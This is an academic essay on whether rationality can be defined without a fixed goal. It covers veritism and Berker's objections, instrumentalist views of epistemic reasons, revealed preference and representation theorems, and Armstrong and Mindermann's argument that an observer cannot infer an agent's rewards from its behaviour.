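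Other replies concerned the authors' preference for imprecise probabilities. A commenter asked whether someone who applies Dynamic Strong Maximality afresh at every step would still avoid sure losses. The authors agreed that this person would also need to rule out plans that were dominated from her earlier point of view. They accepted that this requires more computation, but said they were describing a standard, not a practical method for bounded agents.

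A commenter named Lukas then argued that imprecision leaves fewer plans open than it seems to. Even if you have too many considerations for and against funding some research to weigh them up, you might still do better to wait for the next piece of evidence and follow it than to ignore it. The authors replied that this may show that investigating and acting on the result is better than investigating and ignoring it, but not that investigating is better than doing something else entirely, because an investigation has many side effects that are just as hard to weigh.

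Lukas also described a strange result of using a second criterion to choose among the plans that remain. Suppose you could give no advice, say that the research is good, or give advice that depends on what you learn, and the second criterion ranks these options in that order, from best to worst. Conditional advice has better expected consequences than no advice, so you rule out giving none. You then say that the research is good, even though you can't show that this is better than giving no advice, which the second criterion prefers. The authors answered that they meant only cases where every option the second criterion permits is also permissible by its consequences. They were not sure what a person should do in other cases.

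## Whether truth is a goal already fixed

We had to know what Dana wanted before we could judge how she played chess, but we can judge Bob's belief that tomorrow will be dry without knowing what he wants. This is because a belief seems to succeed by being true, whoever holds it. If so, the objection that process-based definitions leave the goal unstated does not apply to epistemic rationality.

Many epistemologists work with some version of this idea. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, quotes it from writers who otherwise have little in common. In the usual version, which he calls veritism, the only ultimate goals in forming beliefs are to gain true ones and avoid false ones.

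### Gaining truth and avoiding error

Philosophers usually credit William James with noticing that gaining truth and avoiding error are two goals. A person who wanted only to gain truths could believe every claim along with its opposite, which would give her a vast number of false beliefs but ensure she never missed a true one, while a person who wanted only to avoid error could believe nothing at all. In *The Will to Believe* (1897), James compares the second attitude to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

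Anyone who has both goals needs a rate of exchange between them. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false one costs W, and suspending judgement scores 0. If p is your confidence in a claim, the expected value of believing it is

p × R − (1 − p) × W

This is greater than 0 when p is greater than W/(R + W), so belief beats suspending judgement only above that level of confidence. Suppose Bob is 85 per cent confident that tomorrow will be dry:

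| R | W | Confidence needed | Expected value of believing | Better attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 | Believe |
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50 | Suspend judgement |

Bob has the same evidence in both rows and cares only about truth, but that goal doesn't determine which row applies to him. James thought evidence could not determine this either, and that a person's fear of error or desire for truth comes from temperament.

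If we let W depend on what the belief is for, we still need to know about a goal other than truth. A pharmacist who is wrong about a dose does more harm than a quiz contestant who is wrong about a capital city, so it seems sensible for the pharmacist to require more confidence. Her standard for belief then depends on the goal of keeping her patients alive.

Another way out is to drop the choice between believing and suspending judgement. Bob can simply be 85 per cent confident, and we can score him by how close his confidence comes to the facts. Unfortunately, there is more than one way to measure closeness. Suppose it rains on four days running. Priya gave rain a 95 per cent chance on three of the days and a 1 per cent chance on the other, while Tom said 50 per cent every time. One standard score adds up the squared distances from certainty, and another adds up the negative logarithms of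 the probabilities they gave to rain. Lower is better on both:

| Score | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic | 4.76 | 2.77 |

Priya is very slightly more accurate by the first score, and Tom is much more accurate by the second, which heavily penalizes near-certainty in something false. Forecasters get the best expected result under both scores by reporting their real confidence, but someone still has to decide how bad Priya's one large error was.

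### Which truths, and when

Some truths hardly seem worth having. Berker's example is the phone number of the 323rd person listed in a defunct phone book for Wichita, Kansas. Alston and Goldman exclude such cases by limiting the goal to truths that are interesting or important to us. But then we again have to ask what a particular person cares about, since a genealogist might badly want that number.

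The restriction is more plausible for choosing which questions to investigate than for choosing how to answer them. Bob has no reason to look up the Wichita number. But if he let a Ouija board convince him that it ends in 7, his belief would be irrational even though the subject is trivial. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, explains cases like this by dividing the standards for belief into two kinds. The value of truth explains the first kind. The second kind, which he calls basal norms, come from the good functioning of the mechanisms that form and revise our beliefs, and they hold independently of the value of truth. If he is right, the goal of truth explains only part of epistemic rationality.

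The alternative is to include every truth. The most ambitious formulation that *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010) lists is to believe all truths and nothing else. No human could come close, and endlessly many of those truths would be trivial. For example, someone who knows that it is raining could also believe "it is raining or there are 12 moons", "it is raining or there are 13 moons", and so on. If each truth counts equally, adding these beliefs would bring her closer to the goal without teaching her anything.

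The goal must also specify when beliefs should be true. Richard Foley's version is to have true beliefs and no false ones *now*, while Hamid Vahid's is to maximise truth and minimise falsity in a large body of beliefs over an extended period. Suppose a student has just read a difficult proof and could work out in ten minutes whether it is valid. Berker objects that her deliberation makes little sense if the goal is to have true beliefs now, because she is trying to be right when she finishes deliberating. Counting later beliefs solves this problem but exposes the goal to a more serious objection.

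### One false belief for many true ones

Berker borrows his main example from Roderick Firth and Richard Fumerton. A scientist has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that He does not. A religious organisation will fund her research only if she believes in God, and she lies too badly to fake it. With the grant, she would make discoveries that give her many new true beliefs and correct many false ones. Would it be epistemically rational for her to believe in God to get the money?

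Suppose she is right about God, and that R is 1 and W is 4. Swapping her true belief for a false one lowers her score by 5 points, so six new truths from the laboratory would more than make up for that. Berker expects almost everyone to agree that the new belief would still be irrational. He concludes that veritism ignores what he calls the separateness of propositions. On his view, a false belief about one subject cannot become rational by leading to true beliefs about others. The name recalls a familiar complaint against utilitarianism, that it ignores the separateness of persons by letting large benefits to some people justify harm to others.

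The example is also awkward for some process-based definitions. If the scientist adopted whatever belief her funders required for each grant, she might systematically improve the overall accuracy of her beliefs, as Yudkowsky's definition requires.

A veritist could try counting only the beliefs that a person holds at the same moment, which excludes the future discoveries. Berker answers with a puzzle about equally plausible claims that can't all be true. If each error subtracts four points and each truth adds one, believing three claims, exactly one of them false, scores −2 (2 − 4), but believing six claims, exactly one of them false, scores 1 (5 − 4). A veritist with these values should therefore believe all six, even though she knows they can't all be true. Berker thinks she should suspend judgement until she can tell which is the weakest.

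Berker's verdict on this case is less secure than his verdict on the scientist. Nozick allowed a person to keep a thousand well-supported beliefs while accepting that a few must be wrong, and the six claims may look like a smaller version of that case. Berker replies that the person with a thousand beliefs infers that some are wrong from the general record of human error, whereas the six claims contradict each other directly. But a veritist who already tolerates some inconsistency might not find this difference decisive.

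He has another example that doesn't depend on inconsistency. A man decides that a woman loves him by pulling petals off a daisy. He is extraordinarily self-aware, so at the same moment he forms true beliefs about this belief, such as that he holds it, that he got it from a daisy and that he formed it on a Saturday. He then forms true beliefs about those beliefs, and a third level of true beliefs about the second. If he forms ten beliefs about each belief on the level below, he gains 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 true beliefs along with one groundless belief about love. Counting only present beliefs doesn't prevent him from gaining many truths by accepting one groundless belief.

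Process reliabilism avoids all three examples by judging a process only by the beliefs it produces directly. The scientist's discoveries, for example, come from her later research, not from the process that produced her belief in God. Berker finds this restriction arbitrary and constructs a further case to get around it. It involves a person who, whenever she considers whether a number is prime, believes that it isn't. She is right about 832 of the first 1,000 whole numbers and about 92 per cent of the first million, and her success rate approaches 100 per cent as the range grows. This habit leads her to believe that 7 is not prime, a belief Berker takes to be obviously unjustified.

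Berker anticipates two replies. The first is to describe her process more narrowly, as judging small numbers without checking them. This leads back to the generality problem, and Berker says he could build a similar case for any description we chose. The second is that she should have used a better method that was available to her, such as trying to divide 7 by smaller numbers. Berker then stipulates that she has no other reliable method, but this makes his verdict harder to accept. If she knows that primes are rare and really can't check even 7, her belief resembles the belief that a lottery ticket will lose. If she knows nothing about how common primes are, she resembles Norman the clairvoyant, who trusted a reliable source without any idea that it was reliable.

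### Replies to Berker

Lougheed and Simpson defend part of what he rejects. They argue that if believing something will have epistemically good outcomes, this can be an epistemic reason to believe it, and that their view can avoid the unwelcome result that someone may rationally hold a belief against her own assessment of the evidence. If they are right, the scientist has an epistemic reason to believe in God, but not one that makes her belief rational.

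A more common reply is that Berker takes the comparison with ethics too far. *How to Overstretch the Ethics-Epistemology Analogy* makes this complaint in its title, and contrasts Berker's charge with the innocent-sounding advice to believe many important truths and try not to go wrong too often. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* mentions a version in which one should believe what fits the evidence because that maximises one's chances of reaching the truth. The grant does not improve the scientist's chances of being right about whether God exists.

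Gélineau gives Berker a more thorough reply. Utilitarians think we should bring about as much goodness as possible, and Berker's trade-offs follow if true belief is valuable in the same way. Gélineau denies that it is. He takes epistemologists who call true belief "epistemically valuable" to be using the phrase as a placeholder for whatever forming beliefs well tends to lead to. Calling true belief valuable in this sense does not imply that anyone should accumulate truths. A person can therefore explain why evidence matters by its connection with truth without approving of the scientist's bargain.

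A process-based definition can judge each belief by whether it is true without recommending whatever produces the most true beliefs. Similarly, a thermometer's reading is accurate if it matches the temperature. If a wrong reading leads the owner to buy ten excellent thermometers, the house will have more accurate readings, but the first thermometer's reading was still wrong.

This reply makes truth less like an ordinary goal. Someone whose goal is to save money will spend a pound today to save ten tomorrow, but someone who forms beliefs well does not form one false belief in order to gain ten true ones. To exclude the scientist, a defender has to add that a process succeeds or fails on the question it answers, and "the goal is truth" doesn't include that condition.

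### Truths a person would rather not have

Even if truth is the standard for every belief, it might be a standard only for people who want the truth. According to the instrumental conception of epistemic rationality, believing rationally is a way of taking means to ends, just as choosing rationally is. Brössel, Eder and Huber (2013), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, cite W. V. Quine as an apparent supporter because he described the theory of how we ought to form beliefs as "the technology of truth-seeking" and a branch of engineering. Foley, who developed the view in detail, held roughly that a belief is rational for you if, on careful reflection, you would think it an effective means to having true beliefs and no false ones now.

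The view is attractive partly because it makes rationality a single thing. If it is right, we need no separate explanation of why evidence matters, because evidence matters to people whose goal is to believe truths just as a map matters to people who want to get somewhere.

Thomas Kelly argued against this conception in 2003 with examples of truths that a person doesn't want to learn. Suppose Dana is about to see a thriller and doesn't want to know who the murderer is. A friend who has already seen it blurts out that it was the butler. Believing this serves none of her goals and spoils her evening. She plainly still has a reason to believe it, and it would be irrational for her to conclude that it was the gardener. If her reasons for belief came only from her goals, she would have no such reason. Kelly concluded that what we have reason to believe does not depend on our goals in the way instrumentalists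 claim.

The argument also works when the stakes are higher. Bondy (2012), in *A Philosophical Examination of the Instrumental Conception of the Epistemic Rationality*, describes Alexei, who has good evidence that his wife Anna is unfaithful. If he believes it, he won't be able to stop himself treating her coldly, and the marriage he desperately wants to save will end. When she tells him everything is fine, he believes her. Bondy counts the belief as practically rational and epistemically irrational. An instrumentalist can explain the epistemic irrationality only by judging Alexei against the goal of truth, which he may not have on this subject.

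Adam Leite replied to Kelly in 2007 that we should separate what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. The friend's remark supports the claim about the butler whatever Dana wants, just as a map shows the way to Leeds whether or not anyone is going there. An instrumentalist can accept this and still say that a person's goals help determine what she ought to believe. Kelly answered the same year that strong evidence for a claim is already a reason to believe it. Kelly's position seems stronger for people who have already considered the evidence. Dana would be making a mistake if she concluded that the gardener did it, whereas a traveller with no interest in Leeds can ignore the map without making a mistake.

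Other instrumentalists consider more than a single occasion. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, argues that epistemic norms have authority over us because conforming to them is useful in many ways. Dana does better with a general habit of believing what the evidence supports, even if the habit sometimes ruins a film. This view fits a process-based definition well because it assesses the habit rather than the single belief. It is less convincing when someone could safely make an exception. If Alexei could disregard the evidence about Anna without becoming careless about anything else, the usefulness of the general habit would give him little reason to follow it here.

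Cowie's *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity* challenges Kelly's side. Believing what the evidence supports is usually good for us. If our reasons for doing so had nothing to do with this benefit, it would be an embarrassing coincidence that the two go together. Cowie argues that only instrumentalists can avoid this coincidence. An opponent might reply that evidence indicates truth and that true beliefs help us act successfully. This explains why following the evidence is useful, but not why we have reason to follow it, so the coincidence remains unexplained. The argument is strongest for beliefs in general and has less force for the thriller, where we have reason to believe something without benefiting from it.

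Another suggestion is that the relevant goals belong to a group. Dana's community benefits if its members believe what the evidence supports, so she has reason to believe it even when she would prefer not to. Gélineau objects that communities could then approve of any useful trade-offs between true and false beliefs among their members. He also thinks that the suggestion does not satisfactorily explain what an isolated person should believe. A castaway, for example, has no community but still has reason to believe that the tide is coming in.

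*Normativity in cases of epistemic indifference* reports two studies of whether people without philosophical training share Kelly's judgement. On the whole they did, but a significant number had trouble accepting the cases as Kelly constructed them, and some of the instrumentalists' replies fitted the participants' judgements well. This weakens the appeal to intuition a little. If readers don't quite believe that the person in the story has no interest in the truth, their judgement that she ought to believe it may depend on an interest they assume she has.

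Berker observes that his opponents can hold that we assess beliefs by the goals of gaining truth and avoiding error, whether or not the believer has these goals. Yudkowsky's definition of epistemic rationality also sets accuracy as the goal, whatever the agent wants, so Kelly's examples don't count against it. Critics can instead ask why a person should care about doing well by that standard.

### Stich's challenge

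In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Stich questioned whether truth is a goal already fixed, even for people who say they care about it. A belief is a mental state, and it is true or false because some mapping connects that state with a way the world could be. Ordinary judgements about meaning favour one mapping, but there are many others. We can call a belief true* if it is correct under one of the alternatives. Stich asked why anyone should want true beliefs rather than true* ones.

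The alternatives need not be bizarre. Suppose a scholar believes that Jonah was a real person, and suppose there was in fact a prophet of that name who was never swallowed by a whale. If a name refers to whoever is at the start of the chain of people who passed it on, the scholar's belief is about that prophet and is true. If a name refers to whoever fits the stories associated with it, there was no Jonah and the belief is false. Most of us have never considered which of these mappings we prefer, and it would be odd if much depended on the answer.

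Stich also denied that true beliefs are always the most useful. In one of his examples, a man correctly believes his flight leaves at a certain time, catches it and dies when it crashes. If he had believed it left an hour later, he would have missed it and lived.

This example shows little about methods, because nobody can follow the policy of being wrong about departure times only when the plane will crash, and anyone who was generally wrong about them would miss many safe flights. Stich had a better example of a policy that trades accuracy for safety. An animal that takes every slight rustle for a predator will usually be wrong, but it may live longer than a more accurate neighbour. Suppose there are 100 rustles and 5 of them are predators. The nervous animal is right 5 times and escapes every predator. Its neighbour waits for clearer signs and is right 97 times, but in all three of its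 errors it fails to detect a predator.

People can often get the same protection without the false beliefs. A hiker can believe that there is a 5 per cent chance of a bear and still walk away because bears are dangerous. Her belief is accurate, and her caution comes from the low utility she assigns to an attack. Reasoning this way takes time and some skill with probabilities, so a cruder response to danger may still work better for a person or an animal that must react in half a second.

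Hilary Kornblith's 1993 answer to Stich is probably the strongest. Stich proposed to judge ways of reasoning by how well they help people get whatever they value. Kornblith pointed out that we then have to work out which ways of reasoning do this and which actions will bring us what we value, and for that we need true answers. If the claim that a medicine cures malaria is merely true*, the patient may die. So anyone who cares about anything has a practical reason to want a mind that is good at finding truths.

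Kornblith's argument works against mappings that would lead us to act badly. Suppose that "the train leaves at nine" is true* when the train leaves at eight. A passenger whose beliefs about trains were all true* would keep arriving an hour late, unless she learned to set off an hour earlier to compensate. We would then have good grounds for saying that her belief was really about eight o'clock. But the two mappings for "Jonah" agree about trains and medicines, so the argument gives us no reason to prefer either. Goldman observed that people often value truth for its own sake. This shows that truth is a perfectly good goal for those people, but not that anyone else should adopt it.

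### How much the choice of truth settles

Setting aside unusual mappings, suppose that we agree to judge methods by truth alone and count the results on the same 100 questions:

| Method | True beliefs | False beliefs | Judgement suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Cautious | 60 | 2 | 38 |
| Careless | 70 | 30 | 0 |

If every question matters equally, the bold method beats the careless one whatever positive values we choose for R and W, because it produces more truths and fewer errors. Anyone who cares about truth at all can therefore criticise the careless method without settling James's question. Many everyday criticisms of how people think are of this kind, including that of Charles for consulting his Ouija board.

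The bold and cautious methods are harder to compare. The bold one produces 30 more truths and 8 more errors, so it is better only if an error is less than 3.75 times as bad as a truth is good. If 20 of those extra truths are as worthless as the Wichita phone number, the limit falls to 1.25. If the cautious method leaves questions open until better evidence arrives, it may be doing better than the bold one by next month. So two people who want only the truth could know every figure in the table and still disagree about which method is rational.

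## Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour

Unlike beliefs, most choices can't be judged until we know what the person wants. The most obvious evidence is what the person does. If Bob packs an umbrella whenever the sky is grey, he presumably wants to stay dry. This inference is so easy that we hardly notice it also assumes that Bob knows what umbrellas are for and acts sensibly on what he knows.

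### Revealed preference

In consumer theory, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one she bought. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) contrasts this approach with treating preferences as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and drop all reference to mental states. Earlier economists had explained choices by the pursuit of pleasure, which nobody could measure accurately.

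An observer can infer a ranking from a person's choices only if those choices are consistent. Suppose a diner picks tiramisu when panna cotta is also on the menu, and panna cotta when cannoli is also on the menu. Under the strong axiom of revealed preference, which Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022) describe in *Supplement to Preferences*, she can't then pick cannoli over tiramisu from any menu that has both. If her choices satisfy the axiom, an economist who has seen only some of them can still derive a ranking without cycles.

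Samuelson's proposal was very influential, but most economists still usually treat a preference as a mental state and a person's choices as evidence of it. Some philosophers defend revealed preference theory today, though Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that the recent defences fail. One difficulty for the theory is that people may act on false beliefs. Lois ate fish without knowing that it contained salmonella, so her choice does not show that she preferred to get food poisoning.

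### What a representation theorem proves

Decision theorists have a more powerful tool for inferring utilities from choices, called a representation theorem. It shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, we can describe her as maximising expected utility for some utility function and some set of probabilities. The conditions always include transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The other conditions vary between theorems.

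The numbers come from the diner's choices between gambles. She likes tiramisu best and cannoli least, so we give these utilities of 1 and 0. We then let her choose between panna cotta for certain and a lottery that gives her tiramisu with probability q and cannoli otherwise, and we raise q until she doesn't mind which she gets. If this happens at q = 0.6, the utility of panna cotta is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The end points were arbitrary, so utilities of 20, 16 and 10 would describe her choices just as well as 1, 0.6 and 0. When theorists call the utility function unique, they mean unique apart from such changes of scale.

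These numbers summarise what the diner would choose, but we can't tell from them why she would choose it. She might love coffee, or want to please a chef who is proud of his tiramisu. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a bank machine would still be a machine even if we represented it as a human teller with a tireless work ethic.

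Meacham and Weisberg make the same point about minds with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he goes on protecting her. A theorist who applied the representation theorem to his choices would still attribute his old desires to him. One could object that nobody's desires could differ so completely from those his actions suggest. They answer that this is a further claim about psychology, which the theorem does not support.

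The Holmes story is a problem only for people who think that utilities describe something in the mind. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (Elliott, 2026) draws a parallel distinction about probabilities. Realists think probabilities represent a real psychological quantity that helps cause our preferences, while constructivists think they are a way of describing patterns in our preferences. For a constructivist about utility, there is nothing behind the pattern to get wrong. But this makes utility a poor candidate for the goal in a process-based definition, because if the goal only summarises what a person is disposed to choose, nobody with coherent preferences can ever choose badly.

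Choices also have to reveal beliefs and desires at the same time. Suppose we see Bob pack his umbrella on a day when carrying it is worth 8 to him and staying dry with his hands free is worth 10. Two quite different states of mind would explain this:

| Bob's estimate of the chance of rain | Utility of getting soaked | Expected utility of leaving the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 0 | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5 |
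| 10 per cent | −15 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5 |

To find out whether Bob is pessimistic about the weather or hates getting wet, we could offer him a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If he puts the chance of rain at 25 per cent, he should pay up to 25 cents for it, and if he puts it at 10 per cent, only 10 cents. This works if a dollar is worth as much to Bob on wet days as on dry ones. If it is worth three times as much when it rains, perhaps because he needs a taxi, he should pay up to 25 cents even though he puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent. (At that price he has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 75 cents that count triple and a 90 per cent chance of losing 25 cents, and 0.1 × 3 × 75 = 0.9 × 25.) Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems exclude this possibility by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world.

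### Redescribing the options

The theorems seem to exclude at least some behaviour, because they apply only to people whose preferences are coherent. They seem to exclude Maurice, a traveller invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. No utility function fits these choices, because staying at home would have to score higher than itself.

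Maurice can explain himself. If he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would look like a coward, but nobody thinks it cowardly to turn down Rome. So for him there are two ways of staying at home, and we can rank four outcomes instead of three:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, when the alternative was Rome | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Home, when the alternative was mountaineering | 1 |

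All three of his choices now maximise utility.

The economist Amartya Sen gives a similar example. A dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a basket, but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding an apple that she doesn't eat changes her choice between an apple and nothing. This violates the usual conditions of consistency, yet there is nothing odd about her behaviour. In another of Sen's cases, a man would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but not if the acquaintance also offered cocaine, because he would learn from that offer what sort of house he would be visiting. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

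Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, try to keep the theory by building the norm into it. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu, and require only that a person's choice be at least as good as every option the norm permits. If politeness forbids taking the last apple, the guest's choices fit a preference for an apple over nothing. The method allows any list of prohibitions, though Bossert and Suzumura don't claim that every list is sensible. If we list as forbidden everything that a person didn't choose, she never passes over a permitted option, so any behaviour satisfies the requirement. To use the method as a test, we have to know which norms she really accepts.

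Broome saw the same danger in redescribing outcomes. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. After three swaps she has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. Philosophers have long used such examples to show what is wrong with circular preferences, but we could describe her as someone who enjoys trading and thinks 10 cents a fair price for it. Mamou (2018) quotes Broome asking "Where will it all end?" in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. If we can distinguish outcomes however we like, transitivity rules out no preferences.

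Broome considered two ways of limiting redescription. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Under both proposals, whether Maurice is rational depends on whether avoiding the appearance of cowardice is a good enough reason to treat the two ways of staying at home differently. Somebody has to judge which differences matter, because we can't infer that from Maurice's choices.

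Broome argued against a view, named after David Hume, that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with each other. He concluded that its defenders must either accept that rationality doesn't constrain practical preferences at all or admit that some preferences are irrational in themselves.

James Dreier defended the Humean view by suggesting that we ask Maurice whether he prefers staying at home, when the alternative is visiting Rome, to going mountaineering. Maurice could never face this choice, because if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, the alternative would be mountaineering, not Rome. But if he answers yes, we know that the alternative matters to him, and Dreier would accept his preferences as rational. Dreier would consider them irrational if Maurice had never noticed that his preferences were circular, or didn't care about the difference between the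 two ways of staying at home.

Mamou objects with the example of a traveller called Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for other reasons. She picks the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves Rome even more. But she picks home over Rome, because visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Mauricette would fail Dreier's test because she likes skiing better than staying at home, whatever the alternative was. Yet her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's. We could repair the test by asking about every such imaginary comparison, but Mamou finds it implausible that people must go through them all to count as rational. He thinks decision theory takes the description of the options as given, and that we need a separate theory of which features are relevant to the person choosing.

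Dreier and Mamou describe the options according to the person's own concerns, while Broome appeals to what it is rational to prefer. Their approach is closer to how we ordinarily treat people. But we have to know what Maurice cares about before we can list his options, and we were supposed to learn what he cares about from his choices.

### Assuming that people are rational

Several philosophers accept that interpretation is circular but deny that the circularity is vicious. Donald Davidson held that we can't make sense of another person unless we assume that she is mostly rational and mostly right about her surroundings, an assumption called the principle of charity. He compared preference with length. If someone reports that table A is longer than table B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, we look for a mistake in the measurements or in our understanding of his words rather than conclude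 that length isn't transitive. Davidson thought we should interpret "prefers" the same way, because a relation that wasn't transitive would hardly be preference.

Daniel Dennett defends inferring goals from behaviour by appealing to prediction. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this reliably predicts its behaviour and no simpler method does, Dennett sees no further question about whether the agent really has those beliefs and desires.

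David Lewis gave the most detailed account. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, describes it with the example of Karl, an ordinary man whose beliefs and desires we have to work out from physical facts alone. Lewis starts from what everyone knows about beliefs and desires, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, and to change their minds when they see new evidence. He thought decision theory was a tidy statement of such platitudes. A state of Karl's brain counts as the desire for a drink if states of that kind typically cause people to do what they believe will get them one.

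Lewis's circular account still allows for irrationality because of the word "typically". We assume that desires lead to sensible action in most people most of the time, which leaves room for exceptions. Karl can be in a state that usually makes people reach for water and still not drink from the full glass beside him. Charity also allows for mistakes, since we can assume that Dana is mostly rational and still conclude that she plays chess badly.

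But Lewis recognised that assuming rationality isn't enough to single out one interpretation. Suppose Karl maximises expected utility and learns from evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Whatever he has seen and done, a great many systems of beliefs and desires will fit it perfectly. Lewis therefore added limits on what people can believe and desire, so that only "eligible" systems are candidates. His usual view was that if several eligible interpretations are equally good, there is no fact about which is true.

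Representation theorems derive a single set of probabilities and utilities from a person's choices. Elliott argues that this does not really conflict with Lewis's limits, because the theorems treat choices differently from Lewis, and in a problematic way. Maurice's case illustrates one difficulty with applying them. We can't use a theorem on his choices until we have decided whether staying at home is one option or two, and that depends on his state of mind.

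### A planner applied to a reward

The problem is a practical one in inverse reinforcement learning, a field of computer science in which researchers try to program a machine to work out what people want by observing what they do. Most methods assume that people choose optimally, with at most random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a machine could learn without such an assumption.

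They describe a person by a pair, (p, R). The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. All her skill, laziness and bias belong to the planner. A pair fits the person's behaviour if

p(R) = π

Suppose an agent always picks a over b. At least three pairs fit:

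| Planner | Reward function | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | R(a) = 1, R(b) = 0 | a |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | R(a) = 0, R(b) = 1 | a |
| Picks a, whatever the rewards are | R(a) = 0, R(b) = 0, or any other numbers | a |

Although all three agents behave identically, a process-based definition rates the maximiser as perfectly rational and the minimiser as almost as irrational as an agent can be. Whether the planner that ignores rewards counts as rational depends on which rewards we assign to it.

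The same trick works for any behaviour and any reward function if we choose a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. We can also keep the maximiser and give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does, as in the triviality objection, where a utility function like this made every process rational.

Because of this ignorance, someone trying to help the agent may harm her. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and an assistant must choose between a and b on the agent's behalf. If it picks a, it may give her −1 when b would have given her 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, the average loss is at most 1, half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum if nothing limits what the reward might be.

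### What more observation can settle

Even when we know that an agent is perfectly rational, her behaviour leaves some doubt about her reward function. A reward function that gives 0 to everything makes every action equally good, so it fits whatever the agent does. In early work on inverse reinforcement learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero function, but the agent's behaviour gives us no reason to think that her preferences are as strong as possible.

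According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) divided the remaining doubts about a rational agent's goal into two kinds. One comes from the arbitrary scale of rewards. It is harmless, because adding 5 to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. The other comes from seeing the agent in too few situations, and we can remove it by watching the agent in enough different ones.

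For example, suppose Mia cycles to work and we want to know what she likes about her route. We could hypothesise that she gets 5 points for entering the park and loses 5 when she leaves it. Every route through the park leads out of it, so these rewards cancel out and her commute would look the same without them. But on a day when she could finish her journey inside the park, the 5 points would give her a reason to stay there. If we watched a rational Mia on enough such days, we could find out whether she really has these rewards.

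This remedy fails when we are also unsure how rational she is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations she has never met. Even with nothing left to observe, the maximiser, the minimiser and the planner that ignores rewards fit that policy equally well.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

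Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't exclude a planner that always picks the lowest reward, even though such a planner sounds contrived. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Karl's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. If a planner and a reward fit his behaviour, applying the planner to the reward reproduces it, so no such pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. We can make the planner that ignores rewards by adding a line or two to the behaviour program, which might bring it to 10,020 bits. The maximiser with a reward of 1 for everything Karl does is about as short. Both pairs are near the minimum length, but we can't learn what Karl wants from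 either.

The pair we want describes Karl's goals and biases as a sensible observer would see them. Armstrong and Mindermann think this takes a lot of information beyond the behaviour itself. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of Karl's biases would have to give the size of each such effect in each situation. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as a bias, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Under a standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so if all this adds 500 bits, the uninformative planner is 2^480 times as probable.

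These figures are invented, and Armstrong and Mindermann support their conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer with informal arguments. An opponent could reply that the shortest program for Karl's behaviour probably works by pursuing goals, since he has goals, and that labelling them takes very little extra information. Even then, simplicity would hardly distinguish Karl's goals from their opposites. If we reverse every reward and make the planner reverse them again before it acts, we get the same behaviour, and the description is longer by only two minus signs.

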